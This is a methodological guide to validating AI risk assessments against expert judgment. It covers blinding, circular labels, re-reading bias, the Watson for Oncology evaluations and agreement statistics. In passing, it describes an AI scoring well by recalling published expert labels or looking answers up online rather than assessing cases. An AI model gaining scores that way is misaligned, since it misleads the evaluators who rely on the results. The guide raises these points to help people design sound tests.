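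Labels also affect how much physicians rely on information. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to estimate the chance that patients in written cases had a urinary tract infection, before and after seeing a test result. The researchers randomly presented the result as either an AI prediction or a dipstick test, a chemical strip that physicians routinely use, and gave both the same accuracy. Physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI. This may reflect more than prejudice, since they knew the dipstick from experience and many said they didn't understand how the AI worked. Either way, experts who know that a risk assessment came from an AI are judging more than its content.

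*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) found similar physician ratings in an unblinded stage and a blinded one (*p* = 0.90). But physicians used the AI models themselves in the first stage and rated answers from either an AI or a person in the second. Because the task changed along with the blinding, the study is weak evidence that labels don't affect ratings.

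AI judges need blinding too. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked people and AI models which of two passages, one by a human author and one by GPT-4, better matched a literary style. People chose the GPT-4 passage 47.8% of the time with correct labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped, a difference of 13.7 percentage points. For the AI models, the figures were 29.8% and 64.1%, a difference of 34.3 points. The size of the effect may not carry over to risk assessment, which is a very different task, but removing labels from an AI judge's input takes almost no effort.

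The effect varies with the raters and the task, so an evaluator can't correct an unblinded study by subtracting a standard amount of bias. Raters who work for the developer might even favour the AI.

### How length and style reveal the source

Removing names often isn't enough to blind graders. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, compared physicians' answers to 70 questions about medication with answers from ChatGPT 3.5, an old model. They deleted sentences that revealed the source and labelled the answers A and B in random order. Two of the three graders still identified the AI's answer every time, and the third did so 69 times out of 70. The AI's answers had a median length of 186 words, against 77 for the physicians'. At least some graders may have known from earlier research that chatbots write longer answers.

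The graders preferred the physicians' answers in 97% to 100% of cases. Their expectations of AI could explain some of that preference, but probably not all of it, because the AI made some obvious errors, such as describing Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller.

Length can affect ratings even when nobody guesses the source. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, the AI's answer had about 290 words and the human's had 55. Three physiotherapists gave the AI's answer a median of 5 for comprehensiveness and the human's answer a median of 2. Even with perfect blinding, these ratings wouldn't have compared judgment alone, because a person allowed 290 words might have covered as much.

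The simplest remedy is to give the AI and the experts the same form, with a word limit and fields for the risk level, main reasons and recommended action. If the assessments already exist, an editor can rewrite them all. The editor might correct mistakes, add new ones or turn "possibly" into "probably", so a second person should compare a sample with the originals. Using a language model as the editor may hide the source well, but it could also make a poorly reasoned human assessment look better than it was.

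A common format can also remove useful parts of the AI's output. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) had cardiologists review measurements of how well the heart pumps, made from ultrasound by either an AI or a sonographer. The AI could have measured every heartbeat in the recording, and clinical guidelines recommend using several, but the researchers showed the cardiologists a measurement from only one so that they wouldn't recognise the AI's work. Cardiologists substantially changed 16.8% of the AI's measurements and 27.2% of the sonographers'. These figures therefore apply to a restricted version of the AI. Similarly, if a risk assessment product will show users a long explanation, a validation study should also test that explanation in its original form and report the results separately.

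### Testing whether the blinding worked

Evaluators can ask graders to guess whether an AI or a human wrote each assessment, with "don't know" as an option. The *Bang index* is the number of correct guesses minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the number of responses, including don't-knows. Evaluators calculate it separately for the AI and human assessments. It runs from −1, when every response is a wrong guess, to 1, when every response is a correct guess, and 0 is consistent with perfect blinding.

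Suppose graders see 100 AI assessments and guess "AI" for 60, "human" for 20 and "don't know" for 20. The index is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.40, which on its own suggests that they can often spot the AI. But if they give the same answers about 100 human assessments, the index for those is (20 − 60)/100 = −0.40. The graders tend to guess "AI" whichever kind they see, and can't tell the two apart.

Graders can assume that a person wrote whatever they read. In *Rethinking Pediatric Asthma Education Through Large Language Model Generation and Simplification*, 80.6% of participants who read expert-written material identified its source, but only 7.3% of those who read AI-generated material did. Most participants in both groups thought a person had written the material, so the first figure alone would wrongly suggest that the blinding had failed.

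*Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) compares the Bang index with two others. The James index runs from 0, when every guess is right, to 1, when blinding is perfect, and gives the most weight to "don't know" answers. The Simple index leaves those answers out. It is the share of AI assessments that graders guess are by AI minus the share of human assessments that they guess are by AI, so 0 is ideal. The first two rows of this table use invented counts, and the third uses a hypothetical example from the tutorial.

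| Situation | Guesses about AI assessments (AI / human / don't know) | Guesses about human assessments (AI / human / don't know) | James | Bang (AI, human) | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graders can often tell | 60 / 20 / 20 | 20 / 60 / 20 | 0.40 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Graders suspect AI everywhere | 60 / 20 / 20 | 60 / 20 / 20 | 0.60 | 0.40, −0.40 | 0 |
| Few guess, but all are right | 15 / 0 / 85 | 0 / 15 / 85 | 0.85 | 0.15, 0.15 | 1.00 |
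| Heart trial by He and colleagues | 557 / 427 / 756 | 418 / 573 / 764 | 0.68 | 0.07, 0.09 | 0.14 |

When few graders guess but all who do are right, the blinding looks successful on the James and Bang indices and completely unsuccessful on the Simple index. How to interpret this depends largely on why 85 graders answered "don't know". *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* points out that this answer may come from cautious people who do have a suspicion. An evaluator can ask these graders to guess anyway, and should publish the raw counts regardless of the index used.

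In the heart trial, both Bang values fall within the usual limits of −0.2 and 0.2, which Muñoz Laguna and colleagues call ad hoc. The cardiologists did slightly better than chance, but probably not by enough to explain the AI's advantage. (The trial paper's text attaches each Bang value to the wrong group. The counts in its table give the values shown here.)

Asking raters to guess whether an AI produced an assessment before they judge it encourages them to think about the source while judging. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists made this guess before their own diagnosis, though their guesses were close to chance. Asking afterwards avoids drawing attention to the source during judging, but raters may then base the guess on how much they liked the assessment.

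Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, show why this makes guesses hard to interpret. They asked 43 mental health clinicians to rate psychological advice from experts and from an AI based on GPT-4. The clinicians identified the source only 45% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Yet they rated scientific quality at an average of 3.75 out of 5 when they believed an expert wrote the advice, and 2.93 when they believed an AI did. Their belief may have raised the ratings, or they may have assumed that good advice came from an expert. Because their guesses had little relation to the true source, neither explanation would give the experts or the AI much of an advantage. If they had guessed correctly most of the time, the evaluator would have needed to know why. Asking graders for their reasons helps to separate guesses based on style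 ("it had bullet points") from guesses based on substance ("it missed the overdose").

A successful blinding test applies only to the model and format tested. In *Confidence without consensus*, eight urologists read human and AI-written abstracts of the same studies. They recognised 49.3% of the AI abstracts overall but 40% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer who changes models should therefore repeat the test.

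### When an author is one of the raters

Blinding can't hide a study's hypothesis from the person who designed it. Afrasyab's study of medical chatbots, in which AI judges assessed whether replies were cautious enough, shows how much this can matter. Afrasyab deleted the second half of a user's last message and tested whether the chatbot acknowledged the gap, expressed uncertainty or asked a question. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is a physician, rated 50 replies without seeing which model had written them or what the AI judges had decided.

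The two independent clinicians agreed on 37 of the 50 replies, a kappa (chance-corrected agreement) of 0.47. Afrasyab agreed with the stricter clinician on 47, a kappa of 0.88, and with the more lenient one on 40, a kappa of 0.59. With three raters and two possible answers, either all three agree or one is outvoted. The counts therefore imply that all three agreed on 37 replies, the lenient clinician was outvoted on 10, and the stricter clinician was outvoted on 3. Afrasyab was never outvoted, so the majority label matched the author's own label on all 50 replies.

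This doesn't show that the author's ratings were biased. The stricter clinician worked independently and reached nearly the same answers, so the two may have read the criterion the same way. Still, the majority label looks like the judgment of three people but contains no more information than the author's ratings alone. Afrasyab disclosed the conflict of interest, treated the majority label as secondary and compared the AI judges with each independent clinician.

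Those comparisons, which don't use the author's ratings, give a more qualified result than the majority label does. All four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, who rejected about one in four of the replies that all four approved. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician, and Grok 4.3 was slightly stricter.

The three graders in the medication study by Krichevsky and colleagues were also authors of the paper. The team argues that the work needed the graders' expertise and that leaving them off the paper would have misrepresented their contribution. That is a reason to credit them, but it doesn't make them independent, especially when they can recognise nearly every AI answer.

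Authors can still train the raters, but for the validation itself they should recruit two outside experts, or three if they want a majority label. If they can't find a third, they can report the AI's agreement with each expert and leave the experts' disagreements unresolved.

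## How labels become circular

Recruiting outside experts removes one kind of dependence between an AI assessor and the reference standard. Evaluators can introduce others, usually unintentionally, when they collect and revise the labels. For example, a clinician may correct the AI's draft because it seems quicker than filling in a blank form, or a team may re-read only the disputed cases because it lacks the resources to re-read them all.

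A comparison between an AI and experts isn't necessarily circular just because both use the same evidence. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* considers dental AI that looks for signs of infection on X-rays. Experts' markings on the same X-rays are an adequate standard for testing whether the AI finds what experts see there, but not whether it detects the disease. Similarly, psychiatrists who read the same notes as an AI can test whether it matches their judgment, as long as they reach that judgment without its help.

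### Correcting the AI's drafts

Many cases have more than one defensible rating. An expert who would have written "low risk" on a blank form may leave the AI's draft rating of "moderate" in place because it isn't clearly wrong. Each such decision is reasonable, but together they move the labels towards the AI's ratings.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much an AI model's suggestions change the labels people choose. Crowdworkers labelled 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, choosing from 20 themes. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw no suggestions, and others saw themes proposed by an AI model. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's proposed themes when annotators had not seen them, and 81% to 87% when they had, depending on how the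 screen displayed them.

The researchers then used both sets of labels to score GPT-4 on F1, which combines the share of the AI's labels that are in the reference standard with the share of the reference labels that the AI found. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1, tested the same way with its own suggestions, went from 0.44 to 0.79. Each model's answers were the same in both comparisons. Both models are old, and a newer one might start from a higher score, leaving less room for inflation.

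The suggestions also made the annotators look more reliable. The five annotators unanimously endorsed only 8% of GPT-4's themes when working unaided, but 28% to 38% after seeing the suggestions. High agreement among experts is therefore poor evidence of good labels if they all saw the same draft. The labels themselves also changed. The theme of basing vaccine decisions on data appeared in 4 excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with them.

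Some of these changes may have been improvements, since a person choosing among 20 themes can easily overlook one, but the task had no known right answers to check them against. Specialists might also resist suggestions better than crowdworkers do, a question Schroeder and colleagues leave for later research. But even if the aided labels are better, they can't show that GPT-4 matches people who work without it.

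In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task that did have right answers. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors. Participants caught 82% of the mistyped numbers and about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the counting rules. Mistakes in risk assessment are often of this last kind. Deference to the AI probably wasn't the only cause, because just 21% of participants accepted a correct figure that required similar knowledge. The study had no group that worked unaided, so we can't tell how many of the missed errors were due to deference and how many to the difficulty of the task.

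Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the other half, so they missed more errors but also made fewer unnecessary corrections. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. Among the participants who had answered an earlier survey, those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors, which is a reason not to recruit reviewers from a product's enthusiastic users.

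When a study describes its labels as "reviewed", "verified" or "corrected" by experts, the experts may have been editing labels suggested by an AI. A low correction rate could mean that the AI was good or that the reviewers were inattentive. In a validation study, experts should start from a blank form. Schroeder's annotators worked no faster with suggestions, although an extra question about the suggestions' quality may have slowed them down.

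If a dataset already contains corrected drafts, the evaluator can have new experts label a random sample from scratch and report the AI's agreement on that sample.

### Letting the AI's output count as evidence

Diagnostic researchers call it *incorporation bias* when the result of the test under study helps determine the reference standard. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of a study testing whether a hand X-ray predicts that a broken finger will need surgery. If the reference standard is whether surgeons operated, and they looked at the X-ray before deciding, the X-ray's apparent accuracy partly reflects its influence on their decision. The same paper found this fault in three studies of how police identify drug-impaired people, where a field sobriety test was part of both the evaluation being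 studied and the standard for impairment.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that incorporation bias often arises when the reference standard relies on clinical judgment, and that this bias inflates both sensitivity and specificity. The paper also describes *diagnostic review bias*, in which a positive test leads people to search harder for signs of disease.

In a hospital, an AI's influence on expert ratings can be hard to trace. Suppose an AI flags a patient as a suicide risk. A nurse sees the flag, asks more questions than usual and writes a long note about the patient's despair. A psychiatrist later reads the note and rates the patient as high-risk. Deleting the flag before the psychiatrist opens the record wouldn't make the rating independent, because the flag has already shaped the note.

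A label may be circular if someone entered it after the AI was in use, based on records the AI's output could have affected. The clinicians in Hayat and colleagues' study, who received Doctronic's notes first, produced labels of this kind. Evaluators can avoid the problem by giving experts a copy of the record from before the AI ran, or by running the AI without showing its output to anyone involved in the patient's care.

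Statistical adjustment can rarely correct for circular labels. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation* reviewed studies in which the tongue's appearance was, or may have been, part of the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. The reviewers concluded that the size of the bias was unknown and that no adjustment to their pooled results could make up for the lack of independence between the tongue's appearance and the diagnosis.

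### Tuning and training on the answers

A developer who tries many prompts on the same cases will find some that do well by luck. Suppose 20 prompts would each agree with experts on 75% of cases in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 83% on a set of 100 cases, but only about 75% on new ones. Real prompts share many errors, so the gain from luck is usually smaller.

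Developers can also write the experts' answers into the prompt without noticing. Suppose an expert rates a patient as low-risk because the only gun belongs to a neighbour, the AI disagrees, and the developer adds a rule that guns outside the home don't raise the risk. The AI now matches the expert on this patient, but the rule may be wrong for others. MIT's pilot carries this risk because it revised a prompt and tested it on the same ten incidents.

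If a report describes refining the prompt until agreement was satisfactory but doesn't name a separate set of test cases, it probably has this problem. The developer should finalize the model and prompt before opening the held-out cases, and say how many versions anyone has run on them. If the result leads to another revision, the next test needs new cases.

Cases that the developer has never used may still be in the model's training data, because language models are trained on enormous collections of text that can include published case studies, incident databases and the experts' ratings of them. A model that recalls the published ratings will match the experts without assessing the case. Learning from textbooks and guidelines is different, since human experts do that too.

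An AI may be recalling published labels if its agreement with experts is high on published cases but much lower on comparable cases that experts labelled after its training ended. The newer cases could also be harder, so changing a decisive detail in a published case is a more direct check. If the original patient had a detailed suicide plan and the edited version has none, an AI that still gives the published rating may be remembering it. Unpublished cases with unpublished labels are the safest choice for the main test. If the AI has web access, it also needs to be prevented from looking up the answers.

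### Asking the builders for the answers

Held-out cases don't prevent circularity when the experts who built the assessor also label the test. Suppose a psychiatrist gives unusual weight to recent job loss and writes the rubric and training examples accordingly. The AI learns to do the same, so it will agree with that psychiatrist on new patients even if most psychiatrists would disagree with both.

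Circularity is easy to check for when a study names the people who wrote the rubric, labelled the examples and supplied the reference standard. If these groups overlap, outside experts should label the same cases, and the developer should report the AI's agreement with them separately from its agreement with the original group. Agreement of 90% with the original group and 70% with the outside experts would suggest that the AI has learned something particular to the original group.

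### Re-reading only the disagreements

Experts who look at a case again sometimes change their minds, even when they first agreed with the AI. Asking them to review only the cases where they disagreed with the AI misses those changes.

Suppose an AI and an expert agree on 80 of 100 yes/no cases, and a second reading reverses 25% of the expert's labels at random. The second reading is no more accurate than the first. The table shows the expected results.

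| What the expert re-reads | Agreements that remain | Disagreements that become agreements | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% |
| Only the 20 disagreements | 80 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 85% |
| All 100 cases | 60 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 65% |

The AI's answers are the same in every row. Re-reading the remaining 15 disagreements would raise agreement to about 89%, and with enough rounds it would approach 100%.

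Real second readings aren't purely random, and an expert who spots an oversight should be able to correct it, as long as the evaluator gives the agreements the same chance of correction. If re-reading everything would take too long, the expert can re-read the 20 disagreements and a random 20 of the 80 agreements, without knowing which are which. About 5 of those 20 agreements would become disagreements, which scales to 20 of the 80. The estimate is again 65%, from 40 readings instead of 100.

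Laboratories face the same choice when a new test disagrees with an established one. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that positive agreement (the share of the established methods' positives that the new test also found) rose to 95.3% after researchers investigated 62 discrepant results. Rechecking only the discrepant results can raise agreement but can't lower it. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a better approach, in which a separate laboratory retested the discrepant samples without knowing the original results, and the researchers reported its findings without changing the main agreement figures.

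### Watson for Oncology

These problems can affect products already in use, such as IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT published in Scientific American, reports that a couple of dozen physicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained the program by telling it how to treat patients with particular characteristics. It learned the physicians' preferences, not which patients survived. Fortune (2018) cited a later STAT report that the training had used hypothetical cases instead of real patient data. IBM called that report inaccurate and out of date.

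IBM told STAT that specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had also validated the system before its release. Their approval could show that Watson had learned what the hospital's doctors taught it, but not that oncologists elsewhere would agree. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports that, of three US breast cancer specialists, the one who had previously worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering chose Watson's recommended treatment most often, in 84% of cases against 75%. This hints that Watson may agree more with doctors from that hospital, but with so few doctors and a *p*-value of 0.1, the difference could be chance.

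The best-known test compared Watson with the tumour board, a panel of cancer specialists, at another hospital, in Bengaluru, India (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*). The board had chosen treatments for 638 breast cancers between 2014 and 2016, and Watson assessed the same cases in 2016. Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". The researchers counted a case as agreement if the board's choice fell into either of the first two categories, and they reported 93% agreement.

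That figure came from a second comparison. In *Journal Review* (2018), the health informatics researcher Enrico Coiera points out that agreement was 73% at first, and 46% if only Watson's "recommended" treatments counted. The board then reconsidered only the cases where it had disagreed with Watson. Somashekhar and colleagues explain that the review was blinded and allowed for treatments and guidelines that hadn't been available before 2016.

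IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care* was published in 2016, when Watson's agreement with the board stood at 90% after review. It presents the increase in agreement as evidence that Watson had kept up with the science, but doesn't mention that the board had reconsidered only the disagreements. Coiera objects that the board might also have changed its mind about cases where it had agreed with Watson. Because it didn't review those cases, the procedure could only raise agreement or leave it unchanged. He concludes that only the figure from before the review, 73%, is usable.

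The reason for a second review was sound, but it applied to every case, and the board reviewed only the disputed ones. Agreement rose from 73% to 93% because the board switched to a treatment Watson accepted in about three quarters of those cases. A full review would have left agreement at 73% only if the board had also dropped Watson's options in about 27% of the cases where they had agreed. That seems high, since those older decisions already matched Watson's 2016 advice, so some of the increase was probably real. If the board had dropped Watson's options in 10% of those cases, agreement would have been about 86%. The 73% figure is also flawed, because it compares some decisions from 2014 with advice from 2016. Without a full review, nobody can say how well Watson matched the board's judgment in 2016.

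Coiera also notes that two oncology fellows read the records and entered the relevant details into Watson by hand. Some of the expert judgment may therefore have gone into preparing the cases, and the study didn't test whether the two fellows would have entered the same details.

IBM's account of the remaining disagreements makes the claim even harder to test. For metastatic breast cancer, agreement was 45%. Andrew Norden, an IBM executive and co-author of the study, wrote that Watson "wasn't wrong" in these cases and that doctors had often overridden good recommendations because of a patient's circumstances. That may be true of many patients, but no result could count against Watson if agreement is taken as proof that it is right and every disagreement is explained by the patient's circumstances.

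A later IBM-funded study, *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), improved the design. It paired Watson's options with the treatments given at a hospital in Bangkok, and oncologists from the hospital judged the pairs without knowing which treatment came from Watson. Of 313 pairs, 166 were identical, and the panel accepted both treatments in another 53. Together, these make up the paper's headline figure of 70%.

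The panel never reviewed the identical pairs, however, so it could not reject a treatment that Watson and the clinicians had both chosen. Among the 147 pairs it did review, it rejected Watson's option in 75 and the clinicians' in 47, including 28 pairs where it rejected both. In one of those 28, it considered both treatments out of date, and it might well have rejected some of the identical treatments for the same reason. If it had rejected 10% of them, the headline figure would have fallen to about 65%.

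Agreement also varied greatly between hospitals and cancers. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* covers 26 studies of Watson, in which agreement ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%. Agreement was generally lower for advanced disease, older patients and places with limited access to the recommended treatments. Scientific American reports that a Danish hospital found agreement of about 33% and decided not to buy the system.

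### Using experts without making the test circular

A developer might object that nobody can build a good risk assessor without experts. Experts have to explain why a detail matters, write the rubric and point out bad answers, and in a small field those same experts may be the only people qualified to judge the result. The Memorial Sloan Kettering oncologists had a similar argument for shaping Watson. Andrew Seidman, one of its lead trainers, called their influence "a very unapologetic bias", based on long experience that could help doctors who rarely see certain cancers.

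Experts can do all of this as long as the developer doesn't also use their answers as the main test. Of six specialists, two could help build the assessor and four could label the held-out cases. The four may need to use the builders' rubric, but they can rate a few cases without it first, which gives some indication of how much agreement depends on the rubric. If no outside experts are available, the developer can narrow the claim to say that the AI gives the ratings the developer's own experts would give. Those experts can test this by labelling new cases without seeing the AI's answers. For Watson, such a test would have supported the claim that it reproduced Memorial Sloan Kettering's advice, which some hospitals might have wanted.

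An independent written standard can also help. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool* compared Watson with Oncoguide, which turns Dutch colorectal cancer guidelines into decision trees, and with guidelines from the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network. The Dutch comparison is more independent because Watson drew on the American guidelines.

Regardless of who supplies the labels, the evaluator should date each expert's first independent answer and record later corrections in a separate column, with the reason for each, so that readers can see how much any revision changed the result. The main agreement figure should come from the first answers, unless the evaluator planned in advance to have experts review all the cases or a random sample.

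Some developers will still want experts to work with AI suggestions, perhaps because that is how the product will operate. They can measure how the suggestions affect labels by randomising which experts see them. Suppose four experts label 200 held-out cases, and for each case two randomly chosen experts see the AI's suggestion while the other two work without it. Every case then appears under both conditions, so differences in difficulty cancel out. If the AI matches 70% of the unaided labels and 85% of the aided ones, its agreement with independent experts is 70%, and the suggestions raised agreement by about 15 percentage points.

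Adding a few deliberately wrong suggestions, as Beck and colleagues did, would also show how often the experts catch mistakes. The experts should learn afterwards which suggestions were wrong, and none of these exercises should affect a real patient's care.

Experts who see many AI suggestions may start to rate like the AI even when they work unaided, which would make the measured effect of the suggestions too small. Having them label their unaided cases first prevents this, but practice or fatigue could then account for some of the difference between unaided and aided labels. If the budget allows, a separate group that never sees a suggestion should supply the reference labels.

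## Measuring agreement

After collecting independent ratings, the evaluator can count how often each combination of expert and AI rating occurs. Suppose an expert and two AI assessors, A and B, rate the same 100 patients as low, moderate or high risk. The counts in this table are invented.

| Expert's rating | A: low | A: moderate | A: high | B: low | B: moderate | B: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
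| Low (40 patients) | 30 | 10 | 0 | 28 | 4 | 8 |
| Moderate (40 patients) | 10 | 24 | 6 | 4 | 32 | 4 |
| High (20 patients) | 0 | 6 | 14 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of patients for whom the AI and the expert give the same rating. It is 68% for both A (30 + 24 + 14) and B (28 + 32 + 8).

Some of this agreement would occur even if the AI ignored the patients. The expert and both AIs rate 40% of patients as low, 40% as moderate and 20% as high. If an AI gave out its ratings at random in those proportions, it would match the expert on "low" for 16% of patients (0.4 × 0.4), on "moderate" for another 16% and on "high" for 4%, which makes 36%. *Cohen's kappa* takes the agreement above this level and divides it by the most that was possible:

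(0.68 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.50

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. It also depends on how common each category is. The next section covers this dependence and an alternative measure, Gwet's AC1.

A and B have the same kappa, but a hospital shouldn't consider them equally good. A is never wrong by more than one level, while B rates 8 of the 20 high-risk patients as low-risk. *Quadratic weighted kappa* penalizes each error by the square of its size in levels, so a one-level error counts as 1 and a two-level error as 4. A's 32 one-level errors give an average penalty of 0.32 per patient. B makes 16 one-level and 16 two-level errors, for an average of 0.80. Random ratings in the same proportions would average 1.12. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the observed average penalty divided by the random one, which gives 0.71 for A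 and 0.29 for B.

The coefficient penalizes the AI equally for rating a patient's risk too high or too low, although rating it too low is usually more dangerous. It also gives the step from low to moderate the same weight as the step from moderate to high. A validation report should therefore print the full table of counts alongside the coefficient.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters who have both rated every case. *Krippendorff's alpha* works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and the evaluator can choose a penalty for mismatches that suits the output. For unordered categories, every mismatch counts the same, while for scores the penalty is usually the squared difference. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the average disagreement between ratings of the same case to the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from all cases. If every mismatch counts the same, A and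 B both have an alpha of 0.50.

Alpha and kappa differ when the AI uses some ratings more often than the expert does. Kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each rating, so it makes some allowance for an AI that calls far more patients high-risk. Alpha pools everyone's ratings, so it counts this difference as disagreement.

Combining many raters in a single alpha can hide poor agreement between the AI and the experts. With five experts and one AI, 10 of the 15 pairs consist of two experts, so even a poor AI may not lower the result much. To learn how well the AI agrees with experts, the evaluator has to calculate agreement for the AI-expert pairs alone.

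### Scores, and the shift that correlation misses

Suppose an expert gives five patients risk scores of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 out of 10, and an AI gives the same patients 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, because correlation only measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line. But if a clinic phones everyone who scores 7 or more, the expert's scores lead to one call and the AI's to three.

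The *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the measure of reliability in Jafari's study, can take such a shift into account. For a single rater, it is:

variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance between raters + error variance)

In the example, the variance between cases is 5. The two raters' averages are 5 and 7, which have a variance of 2, and there is no other error. The ICC is therefore 5/(5 + 2), or 0.71. This is the *absolute agreement* version. A *consistency* version leaves out the variance between raters, so here it would be 1 and, like correlation, would not reflect the shift.

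A report should state which version of the ICC it uses, and whether the figure describes one rater or the average of several. *Examiner stratification reveals clinically relevant variability in large language model answers* states both. Four examiners scored AI answers to patients' questions about root canal treatment, and the ICC for their average was almost exactly zero for each of the three AI models. The researchers therefore analysed each examiner's scores separately. Despite the low ICCs, all four examiners gave ChatGPT the lowest scores. The ICCs may have been low because each model's answers were similar in quality. When cases barely differ, the numerator of the ICC is small, and modest differences between raters can push the result towards zero.

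*Bland-Altman limits* describe disagreement in the scale's own units. The evaluator subtracts the expert's score from the AI's for each case, then calculates the average difference plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, about 95% of them will lie between these two limits. Suppose the AI's scores exceed the expert's by 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 points. The average difference is 2 and the limits are 0.6 and 3.4, though a real study needs many more than five patients. A clinician can judge whether an extra 3.4 points would change a patient's treatment much more easily than they can interpret an ICC of 0.71. Plotting each difference against the average of the two scores can also show whether the AI is accurate for mild cases but scores severe ones too high.

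Real AI systems show this kind of shift. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* compared AI models' ratings of 48 possible responses to a suicidal person with ratings by expert suicidologists. The correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.93 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.96 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models. But ChatGPT-4o rated 40 of the responses higher than the experts did, and Claude rated 39 higher. The experts' average rating was −0.20, close to the neutral point of zero, while ChatGPT-4o's was 0.67 and Claude's was 0.41. The correlations alone would not show that both models approved of responses more readily than the experts did, which is the more dangerous direction when the task is to catch bad advice.

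In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, Farber (2025) gave human experts and AI models the same fictional case descriptions and had them apply the HCR-20V3, a structured guide to assessing the risk of violence. The AI models consistently gave higher overall risk scores than the human experts, and they agreed with one another more than the experts did.

That second result alone doesn't give a parole board good reason to trust the AI models, because raters with a common bias also agree closely, and language models trained on much the same text may well have one. It is equally possible that the models were right and the experts were too lenient. The study can't show which is true because the offenders were invented, so there are no reoffending outcomes to compare with the ratings.

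The board also could not simply subtract the average gap from the AI's scores. Farber reports that the AI models put more weight on an offender's history and other fixed factors, while the experts paid more attention to recent improvement and the potential for rehabilitation. The gap is therefore likely to be large for a man with a violent youth and five quiet years behind him, and smaller for a man with a short record who is getting worse. Subtracting the same number from both scores would leave the first man's score too high or make the second man's too low, by the experts' standards.

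### Which measure to use, and why words are no pass mark

| Output | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Categories with no order, such as types of incident | Kappa for two raters, alpha for more |
| Ordered levels, such as triage levels | Quadratic weighted kappa, or alpha with penalties for larger gaps |
| Scores | ICC for absolute agreement, with Bland-Altman limits |
| Probabilities | Bland-Altman limits, in percentage points and as ratios |
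| Quantities that can differ tenfold, such as financial losses | Bland-Altman limits calculated on logarithms |
| Written assessments | None until someone has turned them into ratings or decided which ones match |

Differences between logarithms correspond to ratios, so the limits of agreement for a financial loss might show that most of the AI's estimates are between half and five times the expert's.

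Many studies describe their coefficients in words, but they define those words differently. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) call an alpha below 0.60 poor and reserve "substantial" for 0.80 and above. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, Doshi (2026) describes alphas from 0.53 to 0.71 as "fair to good". In *Visual recognition limitations in multimodal large language models*, an ICC between 0.5 and 0.75 is moderate and one between 0.75 and 0.9 is good, whereas the guideline that Jafari's team used for its psychiatrists counts 0.75 as excellent. A result of 0.55 could therefore be called poor, moderate or fair. The scales also apply to different coefficients, and changing only the coefficient moved assessor A's result from 0.50 to 0.71.

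More importantly, these verbal labels don't depend on what the AI is for. An alpha of 0.7 may be high enough for deciding which incident reports an analyst reads first but far too low for deciding which patients go home. The pass mark should be based on the harm that errors would do in the intended use, as Verily's limits for triage errors were. The human baseline should use the same coefficient (see the section on whether the AI can stand in for an expert for how to compare the two fairly).

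A coefficient should also come with a confidence interval. For assessor A, with 100 patients and a kappa of 0.50, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.36 to 0.64. On most verbal scales, the two ends of that range would fall in different categories.

### An AI's agreement with itself

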